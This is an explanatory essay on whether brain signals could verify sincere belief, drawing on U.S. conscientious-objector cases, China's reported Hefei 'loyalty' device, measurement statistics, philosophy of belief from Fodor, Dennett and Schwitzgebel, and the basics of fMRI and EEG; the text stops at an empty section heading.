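# Brain signals as evidence of sincere belief, and why proxies for internal states are unreliable

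## What it means to verify a sincere belief

A belief is an internal state, a condition of a person or system that others cannot observe directly. To believe something is to take it to be true, although philosophers disagree about what that amounts to. An assertion is sincere when the speaker believes it, whether or not the belief is correct. Verifying a sincere belief means finding out whether a person believes what they say, usually because the person stands to gain from a particular answer and asking again would not settle the question. Tribunals have traditionally looked at conduct, reputation and manner. A newer idea is to record a physical signal, such as brain activity, that supposedly accompanies the belief. Researchers who study AI language models are similarly interested in measurements from inside a model.

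The problem of verifying a sincere belief arises in military conscription. In April 1958, Jakobson told his American draft board that his conscience allowed him to serve only in a noncombatant role, and that December he asked for a full exemption. He had an obvious motive to make these claims, but he also gave the board a long memorandum on religion, and wrote that his chief religious law forbade deliberately sacrificing a person's life for the sake of something else. The officer who heard his appeal concluded that Jakobson was not sincere, and also that his objection rested on a personal moral code, which the statute did not protect. The appeal board then classified him as available for ordinary service without saying which ground it had relied on.

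Jakobson refused induction, and a federal court convicted him. An appeals court reversed the conviction, finding that the statute covered his kind of belief. It could not tell whether the board had rejected his beliefs or his sincerity, so it ordered the indictment dismissed. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), which decided his case together with two others. The draft law gave the appeal boards FBI investigators, but they could only collect what a man had done and what other people thought of him, and nobody could check the hearing officer's impression of Jakobson against what he believed.

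### From church membership to "truly held"

Earlier draft laws had spared officials most of this work by relying on religious membership, which a clerk could check. The Draft Act of 1864 exempted members of denominations whose articles of faith forbade them to bear arms. The Act of 1917 exempted men affiliated with a "well-recognized religious sect or organization" whose creed forbade taking part in war. In *Neuroscience, Sincerity, and the Law*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kahn (2015) describes membership under these laws as a proxy for sincere objection. A proxy is something observable that people use in place of the internal state they want to know about.

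The membership requirement also misclassified people. Congress recognized by 1940 that a man could be religious without belonging to an organized church, and that a member of a church that accepted war could become a pacifist through his own reading. The old rule excluded both men from exemption. It could also exempt a man who was raised in a pacifist church and remained a member but had no objection to fighting. The 1940 Act therefore dropped the membership requirement and asked for opposition to war by reason of "religious training and belief". This was fairer to individuals, but it left boards to judge what each man believed.

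Oscar Smith and Derrick Bell, two lawyers whose article of the late 1950s Kahn takes as a starting point, saw no empirical way to verify sincerity directly. A board could listen to the applicant and compare what he said with his past activities and statements. They warned that even those facts could mislead, because many sincere applicants had backgrounds that showed no sign of religious feeling. A federal appeals court had gone further in 1954, suggesting that the best evidence might be the man's credibility and demeanor in person. The impression an applicant made in person therefore largely replaced church membership as evidence.

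Under *Seeger*, the government may not inquire into whether a religious belief is true. The opinion quotes *United States v. Ballard* (1944): "Men may believe what they cannot prove." But draft boards must decide in every case whether the belief is "truly held," which the Supreme Court called a threshold question of fact. Truth and sincerity are independent. A man who refuses to fight because he expects the world to end next spring may be sincere but wrong, while another may recite a true statement about the horrors of war without believing it.

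The Court also had to say which beliefs counted, because a 1948 amendment had defined religious belief as belief in relation to a "Supreme Being". Daniel Seeger had declined to answer yes or no when asked whether he believed in one, and professed a religious faith in "a purely ethical creed". The justices held that a belief qualifies if it is "sincere and meaningful" and fills a place in the person's life parallel to the one God fills for an orthodox believer. Five years later, in *Welsh v. United States* (1970), four justices went further and read the statute to cover purely moral or ethical beliefs, provided the person held them with the strength of traditional religious conviction. They still excluded people whose beliefs were not deeply held, and people whose objection rested solely on policy, pragmatism or expediency. A fifth justice, Harlan, thought this reading indefensible but voted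 for Welsh on constitutional grounds.

No one disputed either man's sincerity. Seeger had studied Quaker beliefs closely and spent his spare time working for a Quaker service organization, and the government conceded the strength of Welsh's convictions. The Court made sincerity a requirement for every applicant without having to decide it in either case, and it gave boards little guidance on how to assess it. Kahn reads the Court as tacitly accepting the old reliance on credibility and demeanor.

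The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the boxer Muhammad Ali's case, *Clay, aka Ali v. United States*, lists three things an applicant for conscientious objector status had to show: opposition to war in any form, a basis in religious training and belief as the Court had construed it, and sincerity. A device meant to replace the hearing would have to test all three. One that could detect honest agreement with the sentence "this war is wrong" would not separate a pacifist from someone who objects to one war and would volunteer for another. It also would not show whether the conviction was held deeply enough to qualify.

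The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, but the question still arises. A law signed in December 2025 required the Selective Service System to register males aged 18 to 26 for the draft automatically, though the effort appeared to have paused by October 2026, according to Anabaptist World's *As global militarism rises, automatic U.S. draft registration may have stalled* (2026). People already in the military can also seek objector status. Mann-Shafir wrote in September 2026 that several organizations that advise them had reported unprecedented numbers of inquiries (*As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis*).

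### Lies, mistakes and professions

An applicant's statement can go wrong in several ways, and a board that treats them all as lying will misjudge people.

Suppose an applicant tells a board that he has never sought a military commission, though he knows he has. He is lying, because he says what he believes to be false in order to mislead it. His earlier attempt to get a commission is a past event that an investigator could find.

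Welsh made an honest error in describing his beliefs. On his application, he struck out the words "my religious training and" because he took "religious" in its conventional sense. He later wrote to his appeal board that his beliefs were "certainly religious in the ethical sense of the word". His original answer fit his own understanding of "religious" but not the law's. The Supreme Court called an applicant's statement that his views are nonreligious "a highly unreliable guide".

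The boards most feared that people would lie about their beliefs. A man who would happily fight in a war he approved of might tell the board that all killing is wrong. He would be misrepresenting an attitude, and there may be no document to contradict him. Kahn distinguishes this from ordinary lie detection, which mostly concerns checkable facts, such as whether someone robbed a store. In Kahn's account, sincerity has more to do with how intense and clear a person's beliefs or values are. This is broader than whether people say what they believe, because a person can honestly report a weak conviction. Judging sincerity still overlaps with lie detection, since a man who feigns pacifism is lying about himself.

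Self-deception is harder to classify. Suppose an applicant is afraid of dying and has talked himself into regarding the fear as a principle. He isn't trying to fool the board, and he would give his closest friend the same account. Whether he really believes that war is wrong depends on whether belief is a matter of what he would sincerely say he believes or of how he would act if it required a sacrifice. A test that looked for the strain of deceiving others would probably clear him, even though a test of the belief itself, if one existed, might not.

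### Why sincerity looks suited to a scan

Kahn's article considers functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Companies had already offered fMRI lie detection for use in court, without success. Kahn argues that the technology is better suited to conscientious objection, mainly because of timing. In a fraud trial, the legal question is what the defendant knew or intended when he submitted the false claims, perhaps years earlier. A scan made for the trial records his brain at the time of the scan, and greater accuracy would not make it a record of the past. An objector's hearing concerns what he believes at the time of the hearing, so he can be scanned while he is in the mental state at issue.

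Two further differences support the same conclusion. In a criminal case, state of mind matters in relation to some forbidden act, whereas the objector's state of mind is itself the main issue. The applicant also bears the burden of proof, so he could choose to offer a scan and control how it was made, which would raise fewer constitutional concerns than a scan the police obtained by warrant. Kahn adds that applicants were typically young, often had no competent lawyer, and faced skeptical boards. If scanning ever became simple and routine, it might help the sincere ones, and its mere existence might deter others from applying.

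Scanning applicants during the hearing removes the gap between the test and the event, but a conviction against war is not an event. A pacifist remains one while asleep or thinking about something else, so the belief can be present when nothing in the brain at that moment expresses it. The hearing is also when an applicant has the strongest motive to manage what others see. And the scan might not stay voluntary, because once most applicants offered one, a board would start to wonder about those who did not.

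Kahn is nonetheless "extremely skeptical" of using fMRI to judge sincerity, partly because of how brain images are made. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Dumit, who studied another scanning method, Kahn describes a series of human choices. Researchers pick the participants and the task, a computer reconstructs a map of activity using assumptions about the scanner and the brain, software reshapes each brain so that it can be compared with others, and someone chooses colors that make some differences stand out. The analysis can also produce false results. The neuroscientist Craig Bennett put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots of apparently significant activity in its brain. An fMRI analysis makes a very large number of separate comparisons, and without a correction for that number, some will pass a statistical threshold by chance.

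Better statistics can prevent false positives like the one in the salmon study, but Kahn's deeper objection would hold even if brain images were perfect. On this view, sincerity is a mixture of cognitive functions, social processes, historical context and interpretation, so who counts as sincere is partly a normative and cultural question. Kahn states this more than argues for it, but the legal cases support it in one respect. Somebody has to decide how much doubt a sincere conviction can contain, or how deep "deeply held" is, and those are decisions about a standard. The objection has less force against the narrower question of whether a man who tells the board that all killing is wrong privately thinks otherwise, because that seems to be a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish.

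A later case in the article shows that it can also be difficult to choose which belief to test. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the owners of closely held companies objected to providing employee insurance that covered certain contraceptives. Nobody disputed that they sincerely believed life begins at conception. Kahn argues that the Court should also have asked whether they sincerely believed that paying for such insurance would itself burden their religious practice. A person could hold the first belief without the second, so an examiner who tested only the first would get an accurate result that did not help decide the case.

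### The Hefei device

The same gap between what someone measures and what others think it means appeared in China in 2022. Around the Communist Party's anniversary on July 1, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a research institute in Anhui province, posted a video about equipment for the political education of party members, then took it down after a public outcry. News outlets around the world described the equipment as a machine that reads loyalty.

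Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party* gives the fullest English version of the institute's own text. According to that text, the equipment combined facial expressions, EEG readings (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) and skin conductivity. It was meant to measure levels of "concentration, recognition and mastery" of ideological and political education so that organizers could improve their teaching. Huang (2022) reported in Voice of America's *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'* that the video showed a man at a kiosk scrolling through material that promoted party policy while software monitored his attention.

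The idea that the device measured loyalty came largely from news coverage. Sankaran (2022), in *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people's loyalty*, wrote that the readings were reportedly converted into a loyalty "score", and noted that no peer-reviewed study backed the institute's claims. Radio Free Asia reported that the device measured gratitude and obedience to the party. In Huang's report and the NZ Herald, similar words describe the institute's hope that the software would strengthen members' determination to be grateful to the party and follow it. The second reading fits better with the rest of the institute's text, which is about teaching.

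The institute's wording did suggest the larger ambition, though. "Recognition" could mean that a member finds the material familiar or that he agrees with it, and the NZ Herald quotes a line about judging how members "have accepted" their political education. Huang says a Chinese newspaper had reported on an earlier system, which a party school in Sichuan built as early as 2017 to monitor members' reactions and "calculate" their loyalty.

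Even on the modest reading, the evidence is weak. The institute said it had encouraged 43 party members on its own research team to take lessons while the software monitored them. That provides no independent measure of which members were more loyal, and all of them had reason to look interested. Attention is also a poor indicator of loyalty, because a devoted member may be bored by a lesson he has heard thirty times, while a secret dissident may study it closely to stay out of trouble.

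Weber (2025) reports in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* that in December 2023 a researcher at China's People's Police University discussed brainwave monitors as a kind of advanced polygraph that would help officers gauge fear or anxiety in the person they were questioning. Weber rates the accuracy of current non-surgical devices as very low. A more accurate device would still measure fear rather than sincere belief, and an innocent person may also be afraid during police questioning.

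### Terms for judging a measurement

A few terms from testing and statistics help state these problems, and the old church rule can illustrate all of them. The *signal* is what someone records, such as an entry on a membership roll for the draft clerk or the blood oxygen level in a region of the brain for a scanner operator. The signal becomes a *proxy* when someone uses it to stand in for conscience.

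*Reliability* is how consistent a measure's results are when someone repeats it on an unchanged subject. The church roll was reliable, since two clerks would read the same entry. Two hearing officers watching the same nervous applicant might easily disagree. *Validity* is how well a measure tracks what its users say it measures. The roll was a valid measure of church affiliation but a much weaker one of conviction. High reliability does not make up for low validity, and can hide it, because consistent results look trustworthy.

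Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants are sincere, and that 30 of those 60 belong to a pacifist church, as do 4 of the 40 insincere applicants. The *base rate* of sincerity, which is its frequency in the group before any test, is 60 percent. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags, here 30 out of 60, or 50 percent. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 36 out of 40, or 90 percent. The rule exempts 34 men, of whom 30, or 88 percent, are sincere.

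Suppose more insincere men apply, so that only 10 applicants in 100 are sincere, while the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The rule now exempts 5 sincere men and 9 insincere ones, so only 36 percent of those exempted are sincere. To judge how much to trust a favorable result, a board needs to know the base rate of sincerity as well as the test's accuracy.

These invented figures assume that someone already knows which applicants are sincere. Such independently known answers are called *ground truth*, and without them nobody can calculate a measure's sensitivity or specificity, or show that it is valid. Draft boards could see that a hearing officer had found Jakobson insincere, but they never had a list of truly sincere men to check the officer's findings against. A laboratory that sets out to build a sincerity detector also starts without such a list.

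Suppose a draft board scanned the brain of a man applying for conscientious objector status. He either has a conviction against war or lacks it. He reads a statement about killing, and his brain responds in a way that may or may not depend on that conviction. The scanner records a signal that reflects the brain activity only indirectly. Software reduces the signal to a score, which the board compares with a cutoff to reach a verdict. He then goes home, or to a training camp, or to prison if he refuses. Any step from belief to consequence can fail, and a reliable step does not make up for an unreliable one. The consequence also affects the earlier steps, because applicants who learn that a score decides who goes to war have a strong reason to find out what changes it.

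## Whether a brain reading could show a belief at all

Suppose a draft board had a scanner that recorded the state of every neuron in an applicant's brain without error. False results like the activity in the dead salmon would disappear, but the board would still have to know what to look for. A radiologist can find a tumor because a tumor is a lump of tissue with a recognizable appearance. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief is also a physical thing that can be recognized, and their accounts imply different tasks for the scanner.

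### Four accounts of belief

Many philosophers think of a belief as something stored in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, then remembers it days later during a video about molluscs and tells their daughter. On this view, Kai stored a representation of the fact, which later caused the remark. Jerry Fodor held that such representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought", roughly as a computer running a spreadsheet holds an internal string meaning that cell A1 contains a 4. For Fodor, a person believes something when they have an inner sentence with that meaning and it plays the part that beliefs play in reasoning and planning. Philosophers describe such a sentence metaphorically as being in the person's "belief box".

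The scanner is most likely to work if Fodor is right, because there would be a physical item to find. The technicians would still have to translate the inner language and tell whether a sentence was in the belief box or was merely something the applicant hoped, feared or had memorized. Other philosophers think the representations are more like maps than sentences. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also shows that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without a separate entry for each fact. If beliefs work like that, a technician who searched for "killing is wrong" would find no separate item, and would have to interpret much of the map to learn whether the applicant believed it.

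The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief is a pattern of dispositions, not a stored item. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he uses the example of beer in a fridge. Someone who believes it is there is disposed to go to the fridge when they want a beer, and to feel surprise if they find none there. They can have these dispositions while doing nothing relevant, just as a vase is fragile while it sits on a shelf. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he accuses his opponents of treating a cartoon sketch of the mind as its real architecture.

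Older dispositional accounts mentioned only outward behavior, so they had trouble with people who hide their beliefs, the people a sincerity test is meant for. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong might have behaved exactly like a loyal citizen. Schwitzgebel's version also counts what the Muscovite says silently to himself and the disapproval he feels. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject this revised account too. If Schwitzgebel's account is right, the scanner would have to show how an applicant would act, feel and reason in many situations, most of which he will never be in. A complete record of his brain might allow this in principle, just as someone who knows the structure of glass can predict that a vase will break, but the technicians would have to predict his behavior as a whole to learn one belief.

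Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett connected belief to how an observer makes sense of someone's behavior. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions, an observer who knew only the physics of her body would see no pattern in her actions, but they make sense if she believes that a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having a belief consists in fitting such a pattern. He and Davidson both accepted that two incompatible interpretations can sometimes fit a person equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. A brain recording could help an observer predict Heddy's behavior, but if there is no such fact, even a perfect scanner could not determine which interpretation is correct.

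Functionalists define a belief by what causes it and what it causes. They compare it to a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it stores and returns data in the right way. Seeing a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. Believing that an action will bring about something one wants typically causes an intention to act, and a belief typically leads to an assertion when conditions favor candor. One can combine this view with one of the others. Fodor was a functionalist about stored sentences, and Dennett's account also has a functionalist form.

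If functionalists are right, technicians could not identify a belief from a snapshot of a brain state. They would have to trace what caused the state and what it went on to cause. Different arrangements of neurons might also fill the same role in two people's brains, so a pattern that indicated belief in one person might not indicate it in another. Convictions may differ in their roles, too. Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes mundane beliefs, such as that the light switch is to the left, from "groupish" ones, such as that God is a Trinity, which work by signaling membership in a group. If he is right, a scanner calibrated on mundane beliefs might miss the kind that draft boards ask about.

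### Standing beliefs and passing thoughts

Someone asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Philosophers call this a standing belief, and they call a belief occurrent when it is at the front of someone's mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief may be occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, but it is a standing belief the rest of the time.

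An fMRI scanner records brain activity, so at best it can detect an occurrent belief. To study a belief, an experimenter has to bring it to mind, usually by showing the person a sentence and asking for a response, and then record the next few seconds of activity. A standing belief presumably depends on lasting connections between neurons, which the imaginary perfect scanner would record but an fMRI scan of someone reading a sentence does not.

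Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that the momentary event is not a belief. Corina, a runner, stops running when she finishes her workout, but Armando, who believes that New York City may not exist in 200 years, does not stop believing it when he thinks about something else. Schwitzgebel therefore calls the event a judgment, a passing affirmation that something is true. Judgments are normally good evidence of beliefs, but a person can judge that something is true without believing it.

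If an examiner scanning a conscientious objector asks whether he would use force to stop a robber from killing a stranger, he may never have thought about it, and the scan would then record him making up his mind. A lifelong Quaker may hardly react to the sentence "killing is wrong" because to him it is a truism, while a man who had never considered the matter until he got his draft notice might find it gripping. The strength of a momentary response does not show how long someone has held a belief or how much of his life it governs, and the board needs to know both.

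### Dennett's argument about brain writing

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, later reprinted in his collection *Brainstorms*), Dennett asked what it would take to read beliefs from a brain. His main example is Sam, an art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know the paintings are bad and be helping his son out of loyalty, or his love may have led him to think they are good. If he knows they are bad, he will never admit it, so he will act the same either way. Most people feel that Sam must believe one or the other. They might expect a brain scientist to find out which by matching Sam's brain states to the beliefs he openly holds, learning the code, and using it to read the belief he hides. Dennett calls this supposed code brain writing. He found the idea tempting but suspected it was incoherent, and admitted he could not prove it.

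Dennett set six conditions that a real system of brain writing would have to meet. The code must have a grammar. Without one, a scientist who had learned part of the code could not work out the sentences Sam keeps hidden. Different sentences must differ physically, and by enough for an instrument to detect. What the scientist decodes must mostly fit Sam's open beliefs and common knowledge, and be mostly consistent. Finally, some mechanism in the brain must read the sentences and use them to guide what Sam does.

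The last condition is hard to meet. Dennett cites research on locusts in which a neural signal accurately tracked wing position. When experimenters replaced the signal with random input, the insects flew as well as before. A scientist could read the wing position from the signal, but the locust apparently made no use of it. An applicant's brain might similarly contain a complete record of a pacifist creed that had no effect on whether he would use a rifle.

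To explain consistency, Dennett imagines a scientist who can write in the brain as well as read it, and who inserts into Tom's brain the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." When a friend asks whether he has any siblings, Tom mentions the brother, and the friend asks the brother's name. Tom may then realize that he has no brother, or he may say that he doesn't know the name and insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Dennett concludes that Tom does not have the belief in either case. To give it to him, the scientist would have to insert many other beliefs that fit with it. A colleague suggested to Dennett that Tom might unconsciously invent the supporting details himself. Even then, Tom would have the belief only because of those other beliefs, so finding the one sentence in his brain would not be enough to show that he had it.

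Dennett next asks where the brain would keep all these sentences. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thinks this is much too low. He believes that salt is not sugar and that tweed coats are not made of it, and he could list similar beliefs about thousands of other things. No brain has room for an unlimited list, so it would have to store a core of sentences and derive the rest. But the mechanism that derives them needs information about which sentences are relevant and what follows from them. If it stores that information as sentences, it needs another mechanism to consult them, and so on forever. The brain must therefore store at least some information in another form.

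The argument allows that the brain might store facts learned in words as sentences. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reads from a journal that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett remembered the line and would have answered "Berditchev" if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, but he would not have called it one of his beliefs. He also imagines a Loyalty Commissar who asks a scientist whether the man in the scanner is a true patriot. The scientist finds the words of the Pledge of Allegiance, but they would also be in the brain of someone who recited the Pledge at school and grew up to despise it. "Recognition" of party doctrine, which the Hefei institute wanted to measure, is ambiguous in the same way.

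Dennett thought that an inner code was more plausible for judgments than for beliefs. Judgments occur one at a time and have definite content, so a finite mechanism could produce any of them. But reading Sam's judgments would not settle what he believes. Even if a scanner showed that Sam's last thought on his deathbed was that he had fathered a great artist, he might have been deceiving himself. Dennett also questioned the intuition that Sam must believe one thing or the other. If everything Sam does and consciously thinks is consistent with both beliefs, perhaps he does not definitely have either.

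That conclusion about Sam can be challenged, because it assumes that a belief is only what makes sense of a person's conduct and thoughts. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations can say that Sam has stored one assessment of the paintings, however hard it is to find. Dennett also stipulated that Sam never gives himself away, which few people manage over a lifetime. And the condition that an instrument can detect the code looks easier to meet than it did in 1975, because Dennett had in mind detectors like frequency filters and litmus paper, whereas software can now learn to pick out diffuse patterns from many examples.

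The example of the Pledge still holds whether the brain stores information as sentences, maps or something else. Finding the content of a statement in a person's brain shows only that the person has that content. To show that they believe it, a scientist would need evidence of what they do with it.

### Juliet and the glass walkway

Using a yes-or-no detector also assumes that every question about belief has a yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel's 2008 essay describes Juliet, an imaginary philosophy professor who has studied the literature on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She often argues for this sincerely. Yet when she looks over a new class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when a white or Asian student does, and her bias affects her grading. If she is on a hiring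 committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She isn't lying, and she may not be deceiving herself, because she may know all of this and be trying to change.

Philosophers disagree about what someone like Juliet believes. Some hold that she believes in equality and that something less than belief produces her other reactions. Others say she holds only the racist belief, or both beliefs at once. She might also switch between them, but Schwitzgebel objects that this gives no answer about what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. He also thinks it is merely confusing to say that she believes both.

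Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equal, so neither description is quite right. He compares her to his computer, which tends to become unstable after he prints something. He could call it stable if his son wanted to play games on an airplane, and unstable if a friend wanted to print her dissertation. Likewise, someone predicting what Juliet will say in a debate can say that she believes the races are equal, while two black students she has treated unfairly can legitimately say that she doesn't. Juliet does not lack confidence, and Schwitzgebel notes that she might bet on equality at long odds.

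*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) describes a different conflict between belief and reaction. The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass-floored walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, 4,000 feet above its floor. Some visitors are frightened as they walk out to the middle. Gendler says they wholeheartedly believe the glass will hold, since nobody with even a slight doubt would step onto it. Their fear comes from an *alief*, an automatic response that combines an appearance, a feeling and an urge to act. On the Skywalk, these are the sight of a long drop, fear and the urge to get off.

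Gendler's essay also uses aliefs to explain other odd behavior. The psychologist Paul Rozin gave people a piece of good chocolate fudge, then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like dog feces. They knew both had the same ingredients but were strikingly reluctant to eat the feces-shaped piece. Gendler herself once borrowed cash because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

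Schwitzgebel agrees that someone trembling on a glass floor believes it is solid, because only a narrow range of their reactions conflicts with that belief. Juliet's conflicting reactions are widespread and include the conclusions she reaches about people, and he disagrees with Gendler about her case. By his account, Gendler holds that Juliet believes in equality and has aliefs that conflict with it, because beliefs change in response to evidence and aliefs change only with habit. Schwitzgebel replies that this exaggerates the difference. When he starts parking in a new lot, the direction he habitually walks also changes, though it may take some time. And Juliet's considered opinion may not respond so readily to evidence, since it is tied to her politics.

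A belief detector used on a frightened visitor to the Skywalk should show that she believes the floor will hold. A device that worked by detecting fear would wrongly indicate that she doesn't, even though it had measured her fear correctly.

The right output for Juliet depends on which philosopher is right. If Gendler is right, the detector should report that she believes in equality. If Schwitzgebel is right, both yes and no would misdescribe her, and the detector needs a third output that reports a mixed pattern and shows which of her responses fit the belief and which don't. This differs from "cannot tell", which describes a limit of the instrument, because even a perfect instrument would give a mixed result for Juliet. Users who insisted on yes or no would first have to decide whether they wanted to predict her speeches or her grading. Better engineering could not settle the disagreement,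 because both philosophers could accept the same description of everything she does and feels.

A draft board might face a similar case. Suppose an applicant sincerely condemns all killing whenever he considers the question, but is pleased whenever he hears that an airstrike has succeeded. The board must either exempt him or not. A scanner might help show which of his reactions fit pacifism and which don't, but the board would still have to decide how much of a pacifist's pattern of thought and feeling the law requires.

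### What an assertion gives that a scan does not

Räikkä (2020) argues in *On the Nontechnical Limits of Brain Imaging* that even if scanners could show exactly what people think, scans probably could not replace ordinary assertions. Asserting something is an action, whereas a scanner usually records brain activity and the neural correlates of actions. A person who remarks that it is raining does not normally make a second, silent assertion at the same time, so the scanner has no inner assertion to detect.

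Räikkä draws on Richard Moran's "assurance view" of testimony, according to which someone who tells you that it is cold outside takes responsibility for your believing it. If you had worked it out from the way they were dressing, you might have been just as certain, but they would not have given you their word. Moran compares this to the difference between hearing someone declare an intention and predicting what they will do from their habits. The assurance is valuable because the speaker gives it freely, so secretly finding out what they believe would not be a substitute. The philosopher David Owens, whom Räikkä also quotes, says that if you learn from a brain scan what someone believes and then infer that they are right, you have not learned it by trusting them.

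Suppose a hiker asks a guide whether the ice on a lake is safe. If a scan shows that the guide thinks it is, the hiker has some evidence about the ice. If the guide says it is safe and the hiker falls through, the hiker can also hold the guide responsible for saying so.

This is a good reason to think that a scan could not replace an applicant's statement to a draft board, but a weaker objection to using a scan to check the statement. The board wants to know whether the applicant believes in pacifism. It does not want him to vouch for the truth of pacifism, which it may not examine under *Seeger*. Even on the assurance view, a scan might provide evidence of his belief. The board's difficulty is that an insincere applicant offers the same assurance as a sincere one.

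Replacing the hearing with a scan would still remove the applicant's public commitment to his position, which other people can remind him of later. Räikkä also notes that presenting a view publicly makes a person think about it and may change what they believe. An applicant might therefore leave a hearing with a firmer or weaker conviction than he brought to it, and a scan beforehand would not show that change.

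A person can also use a scanner to make an assertion. Räikkä mentions the neuroscientist Adrian Owen's work and the possibility of someone who can communicate only through such a device. That person could presumably use it to lie.

### If beliefs depend on the brain

There is a strong reply to all these doubts. Suppose two people cannot differ in belief unless their brains differ too. Two applicants give a board the same speech, and one is lying. Once nothing was at stake, they would act, feel and reason differently, and something in their brains must account for that. A complete recording of both brains would therefore contain a difference between them, and some measure based on the recording would carry information about which man was sincere. Most of the accounts of belief can accept this. If a belief is a stored sentence, that sentence is a physical thing. If it is a disposition, it has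 a physical basis, as a vase's fragility does. If it is a functional role, something in the brain has to fill that role.

A measure carries information about a belief if learning the result can change the probability that the person holds it. In symbols, P(B | m) differs from P(B) for at least one possible reading m, where B means that the person holds the belief. Even a small difference is enough, so if 60 percent of applicants are sincere and 61 percent of those with a certain reading are, the reading carries information.

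The reply has some exceptions. A few philosophers hold that what a brain state represents depends partly on how it evolved or how the person learned it, in which case two people with identical brains could hold different beliefs. This hardly matters for two applicants who grew up in the same town. A more relevant exception is a person like Sam. If Dennett is right, there may be no fact about what Sam believes, and so nothing for any measure to detect.

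For ordinary cases, the reply refutes the claim that belief is by nature beyond physical measurement. It also limits what Dennett's argument can show. A board would need only some measurable difference between people who believe a statement and people who do not, rather than a translation of the applicant's brain into sentences. That difference could exist even if there were no brain writing.

But the reply does not show that anyone could find such a measure. In Dennett's example, a row of nine light bulbs, each on or off, has 2⁹ = 512 patterns, enough to represent the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, an observer who learns the system can read every number, including ones they have never seen displayed. If someone assigned the numbers at random, the bulbs would carry just as much information, but an observer who had learned 500 of the patterns would still have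 to guess which of the remaining 12 was which. A hidden conviction could likewise have a definite physical basis in the brain that a scientist could not work out from the person's known beliefs about Paris or snails.

The reply also gives no reason to think that a real scanner can record the informative measure, or that the measure is the same from one person to the next. It also doesn't show that the measure would track belief itself. People have often heard the things they believe many times, so a measure of familiarity could carry information about belief in the general population, but it might carry none among applicants who had all rehearsed the same creed.

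## What scans of people believing and disbelieving have found

Researchers have looked for a physical measure of belief mainly by showing people statements in a scanner and comparing their brain responses to those they accept and those they reject. Several of these experiments point to the same brain region. How useful this finding would be to a draft board depends partly on what a scanner records.

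### What fMRI and EEG record

fMRI measures the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, which depends on hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Hemoglobin that has given up its oxygen slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, which weakens the signal. When neurons in one patch of the brain become more active, they use more oxygen, but nearby blood vessels deliver more fresh blood than the neurons need. The extra blood washes the depleted hemoglobin away, and the signal from that patch rises.

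Changes in the BOLD signal are small. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) had 40 people do calculations in a scanner. Where the BOLD signal rose, it typically rose by 0.37 percent, while blood flow rose by 6.5 percent and oxygen use by 3.1 percent. The BOLD response is also slow, peaking several seconds after the neurons respond.

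Getting from this signal to a colored map takes several more steps. Harris, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, recorded an image of the brain every two seconds while people judged statements. Software corrected the images for head movement, blurred them slightly to reduce noise, and stretched each brain to fit a standard atlas. The researchers then fitted an equation to each voxel, which is one of the small blocks that make up the image:

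y(t) = b₁x₁(t) + b₂x₂(t) + … + e(t)

Here y(t) is the voxel's signal over time. Each x(t) is the signal expected if the voxel responded to one kind of event, such as reading a religious statement and judging it true. Each b is the size of that response, and e(t) is the part of the signal the equation doesn't explain. Harris and colleagues had four kinds of event (religious or nonreligious statements, judged true or false), and added terms for head movement and for how long people took to answer. To compare belief with disbelief, they subtracted the b for "false" from the b for "true" and tested whether the difference was consistent across people. The colors on the map show the strength of that statistical result, so a bright spot can come from a tiny difference that nearly everyone showed.

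EEG records voltage at the scalp, produced by many neurons acting together. In Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013), *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*, participants wore a net of 256 electrodes that took 250 readings a second. The researchers removed the effects of eye blinks and split the signal into frequency bands, from slow delta waves (below 4 cycles per second) to fast gamma waves (20 to 45). EEG can separate two events half a second apart, which fMRI would probably merge. But the skull smears the voltage, which makes it hard to locate a signal's source in the brain.

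### When blood oxygen and brain activity come apart

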